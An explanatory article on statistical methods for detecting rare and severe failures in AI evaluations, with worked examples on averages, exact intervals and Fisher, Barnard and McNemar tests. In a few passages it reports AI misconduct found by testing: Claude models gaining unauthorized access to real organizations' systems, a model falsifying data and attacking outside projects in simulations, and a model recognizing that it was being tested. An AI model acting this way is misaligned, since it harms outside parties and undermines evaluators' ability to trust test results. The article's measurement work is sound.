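# Statistical tests for rare and severe failures in AI evaluations

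## What evaluations of rare failures measure

An AI evaluation tests how an AI system behaves. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks or questions, collects the outputs, and has a grader (a person, a program or another AI model) decide whether each output is a failure, or how bad it is. Many evaluations compare two versions of a system, such as a language model before and after a new kind of training, or a chatbot with and without a filter on its answers. If the change makes every answer a little worse, the average score will show it once the evaluation is large enough. But some changes that matter for safety make a handful of outputs much worse and leave nearly all the others as they were. Others make a dangerous output that almost never occurs slightly more common. Statisticians have built tests for such effects, many of them long before language models existed, for fields such as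 genetics, insurance and flood control.

### The evaluation as an experiment

The paper *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing language models, points out that an evaluation result is a noisy estimate of something nobody can observe directly. A language model usually picks each word at random from likely candidates, so two tests of the same model can give results that differ by more than the published gap between two different models. An evaluator who sees a difference needs to know how easily chance could have produced it.

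The standard approach is to treat the evaluation as an experiment with two arms. The treated arm gets the intervention (the training method, safeguard or new model version under study), and the control arm does not. The null hypothesis is that the intervention changes nothing, so any difference between the arms is due to chance. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one in the data if the null hypothesis were true. It is often misread as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. By convention, evaluators call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%, which means that about one in twenty tests of an intervention with no effect will give a false positive. A two-sided test counts differences in both directions, which is sensible for a safeguard that could do harm.

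A permutation test produces a p-value with few assumptions about how the data are distributed. Suppose a developer trains three models with a new method and three without it, then counts each model's failures on the same test set. The models trained without the method fail 1, 2 and 4 times, and those trained with it fail 5, 7 and 30 times, a difference in averages of about 11.7. If the method had no effect, any three of the six models could equally well have been labeled "treated", which gives 20 possible labelings. Only the actual labeling and its reverse produce a difference that large, so the two-sided p-value is 2 in 20, or 10%. No result with three models per group can give a smaller p-value. With four per group there are 70 labelings, and the smallest possible p-value drops to just under 3%.

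To estimate the size of an effect, an evaluator needs a confidence interval. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a set of recommendations from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calculates this interval from the standard error, the typical distance between a sample's average and the true average. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the sample average, and over many repeated evaluations about 95% of such intervals contain the true value. The method relies on the averages of many independent observations following a bell curve, and it becomes unreliable when an evaluation contains only two or three failures.

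Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a stated size when the effect exists. It rises with the number of units and the size of the effect, and falls as the data get noisier. At 80% power, a common target, a test misses one in five real effects of that size. Many evaluations of rare failures have far less power, so a finding of "no significant difference" provides almost no reassurance.

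### Training runs, prompts and sampled outputs

A unit is the thing that receives a condition and counts as one independent observation. For language models, the unit could be a training run, a prompt or an output, each nested within the one before. Training again on the same data with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training) gives a slightly different model. The evaluator gives each model many prompts, and each prompt can lead to many different outputs. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), on when an evaluator can stop collecting data, describes the lower two levels as responses nested within prompts and prompts nested within combinations of model and task.

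Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, worked at all three levels. They fine-tuned two small open models on harmless instruction data, using five random seeds for each combination of model and data, and gave each resulting model 440 unsafe requests. For some models they repeated the sampling five times. Their harmfulness score is the share of requests a model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, five versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in seed scored between 0.73 and 0.82. Random sampling of the outputs accounts for part of that spread, but a developer who trained one model per arm could still mistake a chance difference of nine percentage points for an effect of the intervention.

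At the lowest level the basic quantity is the elicitation probability: the probability that one sampled output to a given prompt shows the failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define it for a prompt *x* as

p(x) = P(B(o) = 1),

where *o* is one output that the model samples in response to *x*, and B(o) is 1 if the output shows the behavior and 0 if it does not. A single output is a yes or a no, while p(x) can take any value from 0 to 1, and an evaluator can estimate it by sampling the same prompt many times. The number of failures in *m* independent outputs then follows a binomial distribution, the distribution of heads in *m* tosses of a biased coin. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses the same model for counts of correct answers, with a separate probability for each prompt. Jones and colleagues found many prompts whose elicitation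 probability is below 1% but above zero, including some that the model refuses on most attempts.

The nesting limits what extra data can achieve. With *n* independent prompts and *k* outputs for each, the variance of the average failure rate is

(V₁ + V₂ / k) / n,

where V₁ is the variance of the elicitation probability from prompt to prompt, and V₂ is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single output around its own prompt's rate. Sampling more outputs per prompt shrinks only the V₂ term. A thousand outputs to each of ten prompts pin down those ten prompts very well and leave the evaluator nearly ignorant about all the others. Variation between training runs does not appear in the formula at all, and no number of prompts or outputs from a single run will reveal it.

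Prompts can also resemble each other, as when several questions are about the same passage. Anthropic found that accounting for such groups can more than triple the standard error. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, recommends explicit statistical models that separate the sources of variation in scores. The unit of analysis depends on where the intervention acts. A training method acts on whole training runs, while a filter can act on single outputs.

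### Three kinds of tail effect

A tail effect is one that appears mainly in the worst outcomes or in a small share of units. At least three situations fit that description, and a test that suits one can be nearly useless for another.

A failure may be binary and rare on every prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five open models without using jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B picked the most likely word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random outputs per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the two figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These results call for some caution because the grader was also a language model. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless outputs, it would mark about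 63% of requests as having produced harm even if every output were harmless. Still, a low failure rate across many prompts would produce this pattern. If an intervention raised that rate from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000, the only sign would be a slightly higher count of failures.

A different problem arises when an intervention has a large effect on a small fraction of units, written ε, and none on the rest. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an example from ordinary operations. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. Early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback, and the company's evaluations did not capture the problem.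 After a further change to the servers, the error affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, on August 31. The harm was limited to poor answers, and Anthropic gives no figure for how far quality fell on a misrouted request. The example still fits the definition, because ε was about 0.008 at first and this error did not affect the other 99.2% of requests.

A count of failures doesn't show whether the risk is spread evenly across prompts or concentrated in a few. An evaluator who samples one output for each of 1,000 prompts should expect one failure if every prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.001. The evaluator will also see one failure if one prompt always fails and the other 999 never do. Sampling ten outputs per prompt distinguishes the two cases, because the evenly spread risk would produce about ten failures across about ten prompts, while the single bad prompt would fail all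 ten times.

In other evaluations, failure is a matter of degree, and a few extreme severity scores make up much of the total harm. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) had three AI models grade the answers of eleven language models to 901 socially sensitive prompts for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average severity, 0.158, but its average depended most on a few dozen prompts. Its worst 5% of prompts, about 45, averaged 1.689 and so accounted for about 53% of its total severity (0.05 × 1.689 / 0.158). For Llama 3.1 405B, which had the highest average, the worst 5% accounted for about 19%.

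It is hard to say how much of this concentration comes from the models rather than from the scoring. The severity score is a logarithmic transformation of the graders' ratings, which run from 0 to 1. A combined rating of 0.99 counts twice as much as one of 0.90, and a different scale would give a different share. The graders were also AI models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they did not know whose answers they were grading. No one has calibrated their ratings against harm to real people.

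Actual failures can mix these situations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over their own judgments and decisions. The most common severe form, a potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates of severe problems were substantially higher in personal domains such as relationships and lifestyle. Even at a rate of exactly one in a thousand, a test set of 300 conversations drawn from the whole would contain no cases about three times in four.

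### From the test set to deployment

If each query has a one-in-a-million probability of failure, an operator should expect one failure per million queries. The expected number of failures in *n* queries with failure probability *p* is *n* × *p*. If the queries are independent, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 63% for a million queries. This is below 100% because some batches of a million contain two or three failures and others contain none. The expected number and the probability are close only when *n* × *p* is well below 1, a condition that Angell and colleagues overlook when they use the same example. When prompts differ in their elicitation probabilities, Jones and colleagues multiply each prompt's chance of no failure, (1 − *p*(x₁)) × (1 − *p*(x₂)) and so on, and subtract the product from 1.

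Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues note, while deployed language models process billions a day. At a billion queries a day, a failure that occurs once per million queries would happen about a thousand times a day, but an evaluation of 1,000 queries would have only a 0.1% chance of containing it. These figures apply only if test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, which they may not. Specialized sampling methods and forecasts can estimate some probabilities that are too small to measure by counting failures.

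Very large reviews do sometimes find such events. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs from its cybersecurity tests. Each run is a single session in which a model works on a task in a controlled environment (Fortune, 2026), or one sampled output in the terms used above. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a Claude model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organization, according to the passage quoted by Willison (2026). That is about one run in 23,500, or one incident per 47,000 runs. Three is the safer count for a test that assumes independent observations, because the four runs that reached one organization probably had a common cause.

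### The running example

A fair comparison of tests needs one fixed effect for all of them to find. Take a severity score on which higher values are worse. In the control arm it follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the treated arm the intervention raises 2% of cases by five standard deviations and leaves the other 98% unchanged. The affected fraction ε is 0.02, and the treated scores follow the mixture

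0.98 × N(0, 1) + 0.02 × N(5, 1),

where N(a, 1) is a bell curve with mean *a* and standard deviation 1.

Affected cases are easy to recognize but rare. About 98% of them score above 3, compared with about one in 740 control cases. A sample of 100 treated cases contains two affected cases on average, but 13% of such samples (0.98 to the power 100) contain none. With those samples, no test can tell the arms apart except by a false alarm.

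The example is simpler than real data. The intervention has a large effect on a small fraction of cases, and it shifts the score of every affected case by the same amount. The cases are independent, and the score has no ceiling. Nobody knows in advance which cases the intervention affects. We compare the tests by the number of cases per arm that each needs to reach 80% power at a two-sided 5% level.

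## Why a comparison of averages misses effects on a few cases

Comparing average scores is the obvious test to try first on the running example, because published guidance on AI evaluations recommends it. This test needs nearly 2,000 cases per arm. Simple arithmetic explains why, and also shows when an average is still the best choice.

### Current practice

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gave that guidance its present form. Miller treats an evaluation's questions as a random sample from a vast pool of possible questions, and the evaluator wants to know the average score over the whole pool.

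Miller makes five recommendations. Evaluators should report a standard error with every average, and use a larger one when questions come in related groups. They should reduce the noise from random outputs by sampling several answers per question or, for some multiple-choice tests, by using the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. When two models answer the same questions, evaluators should subtract the scores question by question and test the average difference. This makes the comparison more precise because models tend to do badly on the same questions. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between the question scores of frontier models. Finally, evaluators should calculate in advance how many questions they need. In Miller's example, detecting a difference of three percentage points with 80% power takes 969 questions.

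These methods are decades old, and later work has mostly packaged or corrected them. The *evalci* paper applied them to a public leaderboard of many models. A third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object that intervals based on the bell curve are too narrow when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred questions. Counts of rare failures need exact methods for the same reason. Some developers report more than an average. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) gives average safety ratings with 95% confidence intervals and separately breaks down unsafe responses by severity.

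### How unaffected cases dilute an effect

Suppose control scores have an average of *m*, and the intervention adds μ to a fraction ε of cases. The treated average is

(1 − ε) × m + ε × (m + μ) = m + εμ,

so the true difference between the arms, δ, is only εμ.

To find the sample this requires, take *n* independent cases in each arm. The difference between the two sample averages has a standard error of √((σ_C² + σ_T²) / n), where σ_C² and σ_T² are the variances of the control and treated scores. A two-sided test at the 5% level calls the difference significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The observed difference varies around δ, and in 80% of evaluations it lands above a point 0.84 standard errors below δ. The test therefore has 80% power when δ equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

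n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ_C² + σ_T²) / δ².

Miller derives a formula for paired questions in the same way. The squared term, about 7.85, depends only on the chosen false-positive rate and power. The required sample size is proportional to the variances, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many cases. Because δ equals εμ, the required sample size grows roughly as 1/ε².

The figures for the running example are our own calculations. The average moves by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 standard deviations. The treated variance also rises, because the arm now mixes two groups:

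σ_T² = 1 + ε(1 − ε)μ² = 1 + 0.02 × 0.98 × 25 = 1.49.

The formula then gives 7.85 × (1 + 1.49) / 0.1², or about 1,950 cases per arm. A treated sample of that size contains 39 affected cases on average, give or take six. Averaging the power over the likely numbers of affected cases also gives about 80%, so the bell-curve approximation is adequate. With 313 cases per arm, the number of requests that Angell and colleagues used, the power is only about 20%.

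| Affected fraction | Shift in the average | Treated variance | Cases needed per arm | Affected cases among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 3.25 | 130 | 13 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 1.49 | 1,950 | 39 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 1.25 | 7,060 | 71 |
| 0.1% | 0.005 | 1.02 | 636,000 | 636 |

All four rows assume that affected cases move by five standard deviations. In the 2% row, which has 1,950 cases per arm, about 41 treated cases score above 3, compared with two or three control cases. Comparing the highest scores in each arm would reveal the effect in a much smaller sample than a comparison of averages needs.

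Greater severity makes failures only somewhat easier to detect, because a few extreme scores increase the variance along with the average. When μ is very large, the difference in averages divided by its standard error is close to the square root of the number of affected cases in the sample. At least four affected cases must therefore appear for the result to pass 1.96, however severe each one is. When ε is 2%, an 80% chance of seeing at least four requires about 275 treated cases.

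Pairing also helps, within limits. Suppose both arms use the same prompts, and their scores would correlate at 0.5 if the intervention had no effect. The variance of the differences is then 2 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.49 = 1.49, and the test needs about 1,170 prompts. The 0.49 comes from the effect varying across prompts, which pairing cannot remove.

Designers of clinical trials face the same dilution when a drug works only in some patients. According to *Theranostics approach in drug development*, enrolling only patients who can respond reduces the required sample by a fraction 1 − (Δ/Δ₊)², where Δ is the average effect in all patients and Δ₊ is the effect in responders. If half of patients can respond, the reduction is 75%, so the unrestricted trial needs four times as many people. However, researchers must screen more people to find those who can respond, as the review *Biomarker-Guided Non-Adaptive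 Trial Designs in Phase II and Phase III* points out.

*Treating non-responders* gives the example of a cancer trial that would need 27 patients if everyone responded to treatment. If only 20% respond, it needs 269, and a trial of 27 would have about 9% power. This is a tenfold increase, while the 1/ε² rule would give a 25-fold one. The rule doesn't apply directly because the trial measures survival times and the 269-patient design uses a test built around the response rate.

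### One yes-or-no outcome per prompt

A count of failures cannot show whether a few prompts account for most of the risk, and neither can any other test when the grader records only pass or fail and the evaluator samples one output per prompt. Suppose the evaluator draws prompts at random and knows nothing else about them, and the elicitation probability p(x) varies between prompts in some unknown way. A randomly drawn prompt then produces a failure with probability p̄, the average of p(x) over all prompts.

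A yes-or-no outcome is a failure with probability p̄ and a success with probability 1 − p̄, so p̄ determines its whole distribution. For *n* independent prompts, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution that depends only on *n* and p̄, and the order of the results adds no information. Two models with the same p̄ therefore produce data with the same distribution, however differently their risks are spread, so no test on these data can tell them apart.

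A model that fails half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the rest has the same average failure rate, p̄ = 0.01, as a model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt. Each should produce about ten failures in 1,000 prompts, and the counts vary around ten by the same amount. In the variance formula from the previous section, the first model has V₁ = 0.0049 and V₂ = 0.0050, while the second has V₁ = 0 and V₂ = 0.0099. With one output per prompt, only the sum of V₁ and V₂ affects the data, and it is 0.0099 for both models.

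Angell and colleagues give an approximate example. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both had a 1.6% failure rate when they picked the most likely word at every step. With 10,000 random samples per request, Qwen produced at least one harmful answer to 63.9% of requests, and Llama did so for 74.0%. The example is approximate because an answer built from the most likely words is not a random sample.

A second output per prompt is enough to separate the two hypothetical models. The probability that both outputs fail is the average of p(x)², which is 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005 for the first model and 0.01² = 0.0001 for the second. In 1,000 prompts, the expected number of double failures is five for the first model and 0.1 for the second. With *k* outputs per prompt, an evaluator can estimate the averages of p(x), p(x)² and so on up to p(x)ᵏ, but can't distinguish models for which all of those averages are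 equal.

Information about the prompts can also distinguish the two models, even with only one output per prompt. If the vulnerable 2% are exactly the prompts about medication doses, all of the first model's failures, about ten in 1,000 prompts, will fall among the roughly 20 medication prompts. The second model would average 0.2 failures on those prompts.

How much a change in a few prompts' failure rate moves the overall rate also depends on the share of failures those prompts already produce. Xu, Han and Friede (2026), in *Subgroup analysis in randomized controlled trials with binary outcomes*, show that the overall ratio of treated to control rates is an average of the subgroup ratios, weighted by each subgroup's share of the outcomes in the control arm. Doubling the failure rate on 2% of prompts therefore raises the overall rate by 50% if those prompts already produce half of all failures.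 If they produce only 2% of failures, the overall rate rises by 2%, which a test would be very unlikely to detect.

### Gains that cancel losses

Dilution shrinks the effect on the average, but offsetting changes can remove it entirely. If the intervention in the running example also lowered the other 98% of scores by 0.102 standard deviations, the two averages would be equal, and a larger sample would only give a more precise estimate of a zero difference.

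*The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) documented this kind of offsetting. The researchers placed about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words before benchmark questions and sampled 20 answers per question with the added text and 20 without it. For GPT-4.1, average accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro changed by 0.0 percentage points, but accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 19.7 points. For gemini-3.1-flash-lite, average accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, rose by 8.5 points, but accuracy on the worst-affected tenth fell by 21.5 points.

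Picking out the worst tenth of questions afterward will show apparent losses even if nothing has changed. Zhang and colleagues used only the answers given without the added text to estimate how large those losses would be by chance, then subtracted them from the reported figures. This removes the average effect of chance but does not make the estimates exact. The gains were also concentrated, and the most improved and most degraded tenths together accounted for 88.3% of the total change. So the average hid the losses mainly because of large gains on other questions, not small gains on many.

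Ordinary model updates produce similar patterns. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) points out that a gain of two percentage points could be a small improvement on every question, a large one on a few, or a mixture of gains and losses. From Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy on 2,000 questions rose by 1.6 points, but 11.0% of the questions became reliably easier for the model and 10.3% became reliably harder. A comparison of two Qwen models is less convincing because the number of questions that became harder did not exceed what shuffling the version labels could produce.

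The clearest evidence comes from *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions, 50 times each, and compared all three pairs of models on three benchmarks. It counted a question as reliably changed if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change remained significant after correcting for the number of questions tested. Average scores rose in six of the nine comparisons, but in those six, success rates fell reliably on between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, for instance, the average on olympiad mathematics rose by 7.3 points, while the success rate fell reliably on 6% of the problems.

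When Xu and Wu shuffled the model labels, their procedure found almost no reliable changes, so sampling noise cannot explain the results. However, they deliberately chose benchmarks on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, and the shares would probably be lower on easier tests. They also found that an evaluator with one answer per model would have seen 87 of the 202 reliable losses as losses, 105 as no change and 10 as gains.

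All of these examples concern accuracy. For safety, *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) used human labels to compare the severity of prompts with the severity of the responses to them. Of the responses, 61% were less harmful than the prompt, 36% were equally harmful and 3% were more harmful. An average could show a large improvement and hide that 3%. But the study compares responses with prompts, so it does not show that a new training method or safeguard made any responses more harmful.

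### When an average is the right choice

An average is the right quantity to estimate when harms add up. The expected total harm from a million queries is a million times the average harm per query, whether the harm is spread evenly or comes from a few conversations. A company that refunds customers for its chatbot's billing mistakes needs to know that total, which a measure of the worst cases would not provide. The average is less useful when a single failure would be unacceptable, and it is hard to estimate when the largest harms are far bigger than the rest.

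A comparison of averages is also the strongest test when every case moves by the same small amount. Suppose the evaluator already knows that control scores follow a standard normal distribution, and the intervention raises every score by 0.1. A score of *x* is then

exp(0.1x − 0.005)

times as likely with the intervention as without it. Multiplying these likelihood ratios over all the treated cases gives a number that depends on the data only through the sum of the scores, and therefore only through their average. A classic result called the Neyman–Pearson lemma proves that the most powerful test at any given false-positive rate is the one based on this product. In this setting no test for an increase can beat the average. With a control arm in place of a known distribution, the formula above gives about 1,570 cases per arm.

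In the running example the average also rises by 0.1, but the likelihood ratio is

0.98 + 0.02 × exp(5x − 12.5).

The ratio is 0.98 for a score of 0, about 1.2 for a score of 3, 37 for a score of 4 and nearly 5,400 for a score of 5. Under the uniform shift, the ratio for a score of 5 is only 1.6. The best test for the running example therefore relies almost entirely on scores above 3, while in a comparison of averages, random variation in the other scores obscures them.

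## Comparing failure rates when failures are few or absent

An evaluator can focus on the highest scores by setting a threshold and counting the cases in each arm that exceed it. Each case above the threshold is then treated like a failure in a yes-or-no grading, and the evaluator compares two small counts, such as four and zero. Statisticians have had exact methods for counts this small for most of a century. These methods calculate the probabilities directly.

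### An interval for one failure rate

For a failure rate p̂ observed in *n* trials, the standard 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂ × (1 − p̂) / n).

Miller gives the standard error in this formula for yes-or-no scores. If no trial fails, p̂ and the margin are both zero, so the interval has no width, as if the evaluator had proved that the system never fails. Bowyer and colleagues point out this flaw. They also tested the interval more generally by simulating evaluations of 3 to 100 questions, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also did badly. It cannot help when there are no failures, because every resample will have none either.

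The problem is much worse for rare failures than in these simulations. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000 and the evaluator runs 1,000 trials, 37% of such evaluations will have no failures, and the formula will give an interval containing only zero. As a result, the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this by using the binomial distribution. Suppose the evaluator sees *x* failures in *n* independent trials. The upper limit is the failure rate at which *x* or fewer failures have a 2.5% probability. The lower limit is the rate at which *x* or more failures have a 2.5% probability, or zero if there were no failures. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is.

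With no failures, only the upper limit matters, and a one-sided 95% limit puts the whole 5% there. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. This is the rule of three. Zero failures in 2,000 trials leaves an upper limit of about 0.15%, or one in 670. At that rate, a million queries would produce 1,500 failures. To bring the limit down to one in a million, an evaluator would need three million trials without a failure. A single failure in 2,000 trials raises the limit to 0.24%, since the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.7.

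Bowyer and colleagues consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide. They recommend either the Wilson interval (a better approximation) or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all failure rates as equally likely. The choice matters less for the upper limit when failures are rare. For example, with no failures in 2,000 trials, the Bayesian upper limit is also 0.15%.

All these limits assume independent trials. If the 2,000 trials are 20 outputs for each of 100 randomly chosen prompts, and each prompt either always fails or never fails, the evaluator has only 100 independent observations. The upper limit is then about 3%.

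In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares secret tokens without leaking information through timing. They counted an ordinary comparison, such as "expected == supplied", as a failure. The original and fine-tuned models typically produced no failures in 2,000 outputs each, so both had the same upper limit on their failure rate and the results could not show whether fine-tuning had helped. Separating the two rates by direct counting took a few hundred thousand outputs in total. Special sampling methods, including the one the paper proposes, can reduce that number.

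### Zero and near-zero rates in a system card

Developers publish system cards that report safety tests when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains several failure counts at or near zero. If the trials were independent, exact confidence limits show which failure rates each count rules out.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Failures | 95% limits on the rate |
|---|---|---|
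| Most severe misbehavior in simulated coding work | 0 of 54,218 | below 0.0055% |
| False data labels, standard prompt | 17 of 10,000 | 0.10% to 0.27% |
| False data labels, harm explained in the prompt | 0 of 20,000 | below 0.015% |
| Out-of-scope attacks, internet access explicitly forbidden | 2 of 500 | 0.05% to 1.4% |

The first row comes from a simulation in which Astra took over real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. A monitoring model rated its behavior from 0 to 4, and level 4 meant that an action was part of a broader misaligned plan. The upper limit is one level 4 flag in about 18,000 tasks. This limit applies to flags rather than confirmed misaligned plans, and OpenAI says level 4 has only ever appeared as a false alarm or in artificial tests of the monitor.

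Apollo Research, an outside testing group, supplied the two results on false labels. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs with the standard prompt. For comparison, Reichherzer and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI card in which a monitor flagged 0.17% of about 100,000 outputs for deception. This is the same percentage for a different behavior, but the larger sample gives a much narrower interval, from about 0.15% to 0.20%.

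For the test in the last row, the UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises and looked for attacks on outside software projects. When the instructions did not mention internet access, 60 of 499 samples contained such an attack. An explicit ban reduced this to 2 of 500. That is a large improvement, but a true rate of 1.4% would still mean attacks in about 140 of 10,000 similar sessions.

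The card also reports rates of "0.0%" in a table that does not give the number of tasks, so readers cannot calculate upper limits for those rates. Zero failures in 100 tasks gives an upper limit of 3%, while zero in 10,000 gives 0.03%. In one row of the table, Astra's rate of service disruption was 0.0% without a policy requiring it to ask for confirmation and 0.3% with the policy. If the 0.3% came from a single failure, there were between 286 and 400 tasks, and the apparent increase is no evidence that the policy did harm.

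OpenAI cautions that observing no attacks in one of its tests does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. Apollo does not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. An exact interval accounts for chance variation under the test conditions, but not for a model that behaves differently elsewhere.

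### Fisher's exact test and its alternatives

Suppose a developer trains ten models with a new method and ten without it, and counts a training run as bad if the finished model exceeds a preset failure limit. Four of the runs with the new method are bad, and none of the others are. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven.

The test takes the total of four bad runs as given. If the method has no effect, any four of the 20 runs were equally likely to be the bad ones. There are 4,845 ways to choose four runs from 20, and in 210 of them all four belong to the treated arm. The one-sided p-value is therefore 210 / 4,845, or 0.043. In general, with *m* failures in total, the probability that exactly *a* of them fall in the treated arm is

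C(n_T, a) × C(n_C, m − a) / C(n_T + n_C, m),

where n_T and n_C are the numbers of units in the two arms and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The one-sided p-value adds up these probabilities for the observed *a* and every larger value. This is a permutation test in which the statistic is the number of failures in the treated arm.

A two-sided test also counts the 210 ways in which all four bad runs are in the control arm, so its p-value is 0.087. A developer who would act only on evidence of harm can justify the one-sided test, but has to choose it before seeing the results.

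Fisher's test is conservative because failure counts are whole numbers, so the p-value can take only certain values. If the 20 runs had included three failures instead of four, the one-sided p-value would have been 0.105 even with all three in the same arm. With ten runs per arm, a one-sided Fisher test at the 5% level produces a false positive at most 2.1% of the time, which reduces its power.

George Barnard proposed an alternative in 1945 that does not treat the total number of failures as fixed. It assumes that every run in both arms has the same probability π of failing, and adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the observed one. The usual measure of extremeness is the difference between the two failure rates divided by its standard error. Because π is unknown, the test computes this sum for every π from 0 to 1 and takes the largest as the p-value. R. D. Boschloo's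 1970 version follows the same steps but ranks the possible results by their Fisher p-values. Its p-value is never larger than Fisher's.

| Bad runs (ten per arm, treated against control) | Fisher | Boschloo | Barnard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 against 0 | 0.105 | 0.058 | 0.044 |
| 4 against 0 | 0.043 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 5 against 0 | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

These p-values are one-sided. Doubling the Barnard or Boschloo p-value for four bad runs against none gives 0.042, so the result is also significant in a two-sided test. Bowyer and colleagues also find Fisher's test too conservative for small evaluations and prefer a Bayesian comparison. If all failure rates are considered equally likely before the runs, four bad runs against none give a 98.2% probability that the treated failure rate is higher.

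There is still a good argument for Fisher's test if the developer assigned the training method to the runs at random, because the random assignment alone justifies the p-value. Barnard's and Boschloo's tests also assume that runs in the same arm are independent and share one failure probability, which is doubtful if, for example, some runs used different data. Running several tests and reporting the smallest p-value can push the false-positive rate above the stated level.

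### How many trials a comparison needs

With ten runs per arm, a significant result is unlikely even when the treatment causes a substantial failure rate. If each treated run has a 20% chance of failing and control runs never fail, Fisher's one-sided test requires at least four failures in the ten treated runs, which happens only 12% of the time. Barnard's test requires three, which raises the power to 32%. With 30 runs per arm, which is a lot when each training run is expensive, Fisher's one-sided test requires five failures and has about 74% power. The two-sided version has 57%.

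Outputs are cheaper, but comparing low rates takes very many of them. To tell a failure rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000 with 80% power in a two-sided test, the sample size formula from the previous section gives

7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.00049975) / 0.0005² ≈ 47,000 trials per arm.

Detecting a twofold difference in failure rates takes about 70 failures in total, roughly 47 in one arm and 24 in the other, however rare the failures are. At rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, this requires about 47,000 trials per arm, or about 51,000 with Fisher's test, which is more conservative. At rates of one in a million and one in two million, it requires about 47 million trials per arm.

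### When both arms answer the same prompts

Evaluators usually give both versions of a model the same prompts. Fisher's test does not use this pairing, but a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947 does. The evaluator excludes every prompt on which the two arms had the same result, because those prompts carry no information about which arm is worse. This leaves *b* prompts that fail only in the treated arm and *c* that fail only in the control arm. If the intervention has no effect on the failure rate, each of these *b* + *c* prompts is equally likely to have failed in either arm, so *b* has the same distribution as the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin.

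*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts McNemar's test for developers who compress a model to make it cheaper to run. They need to know whether a small loss of accuracy is real, because rounding errors alone can change some answers. The adapted version uses the exact coin-toss probabilities instead of McNemar's approximation, and tests only for a decline. In one case, compression lowered the accuracy of a Llama model with eight billion parameters by 0.79 percentage points over several benchmarks. An analysis that treated the two sets of scores as independent would have missed the loss, but the paired test gave a p-value of 0.000017.

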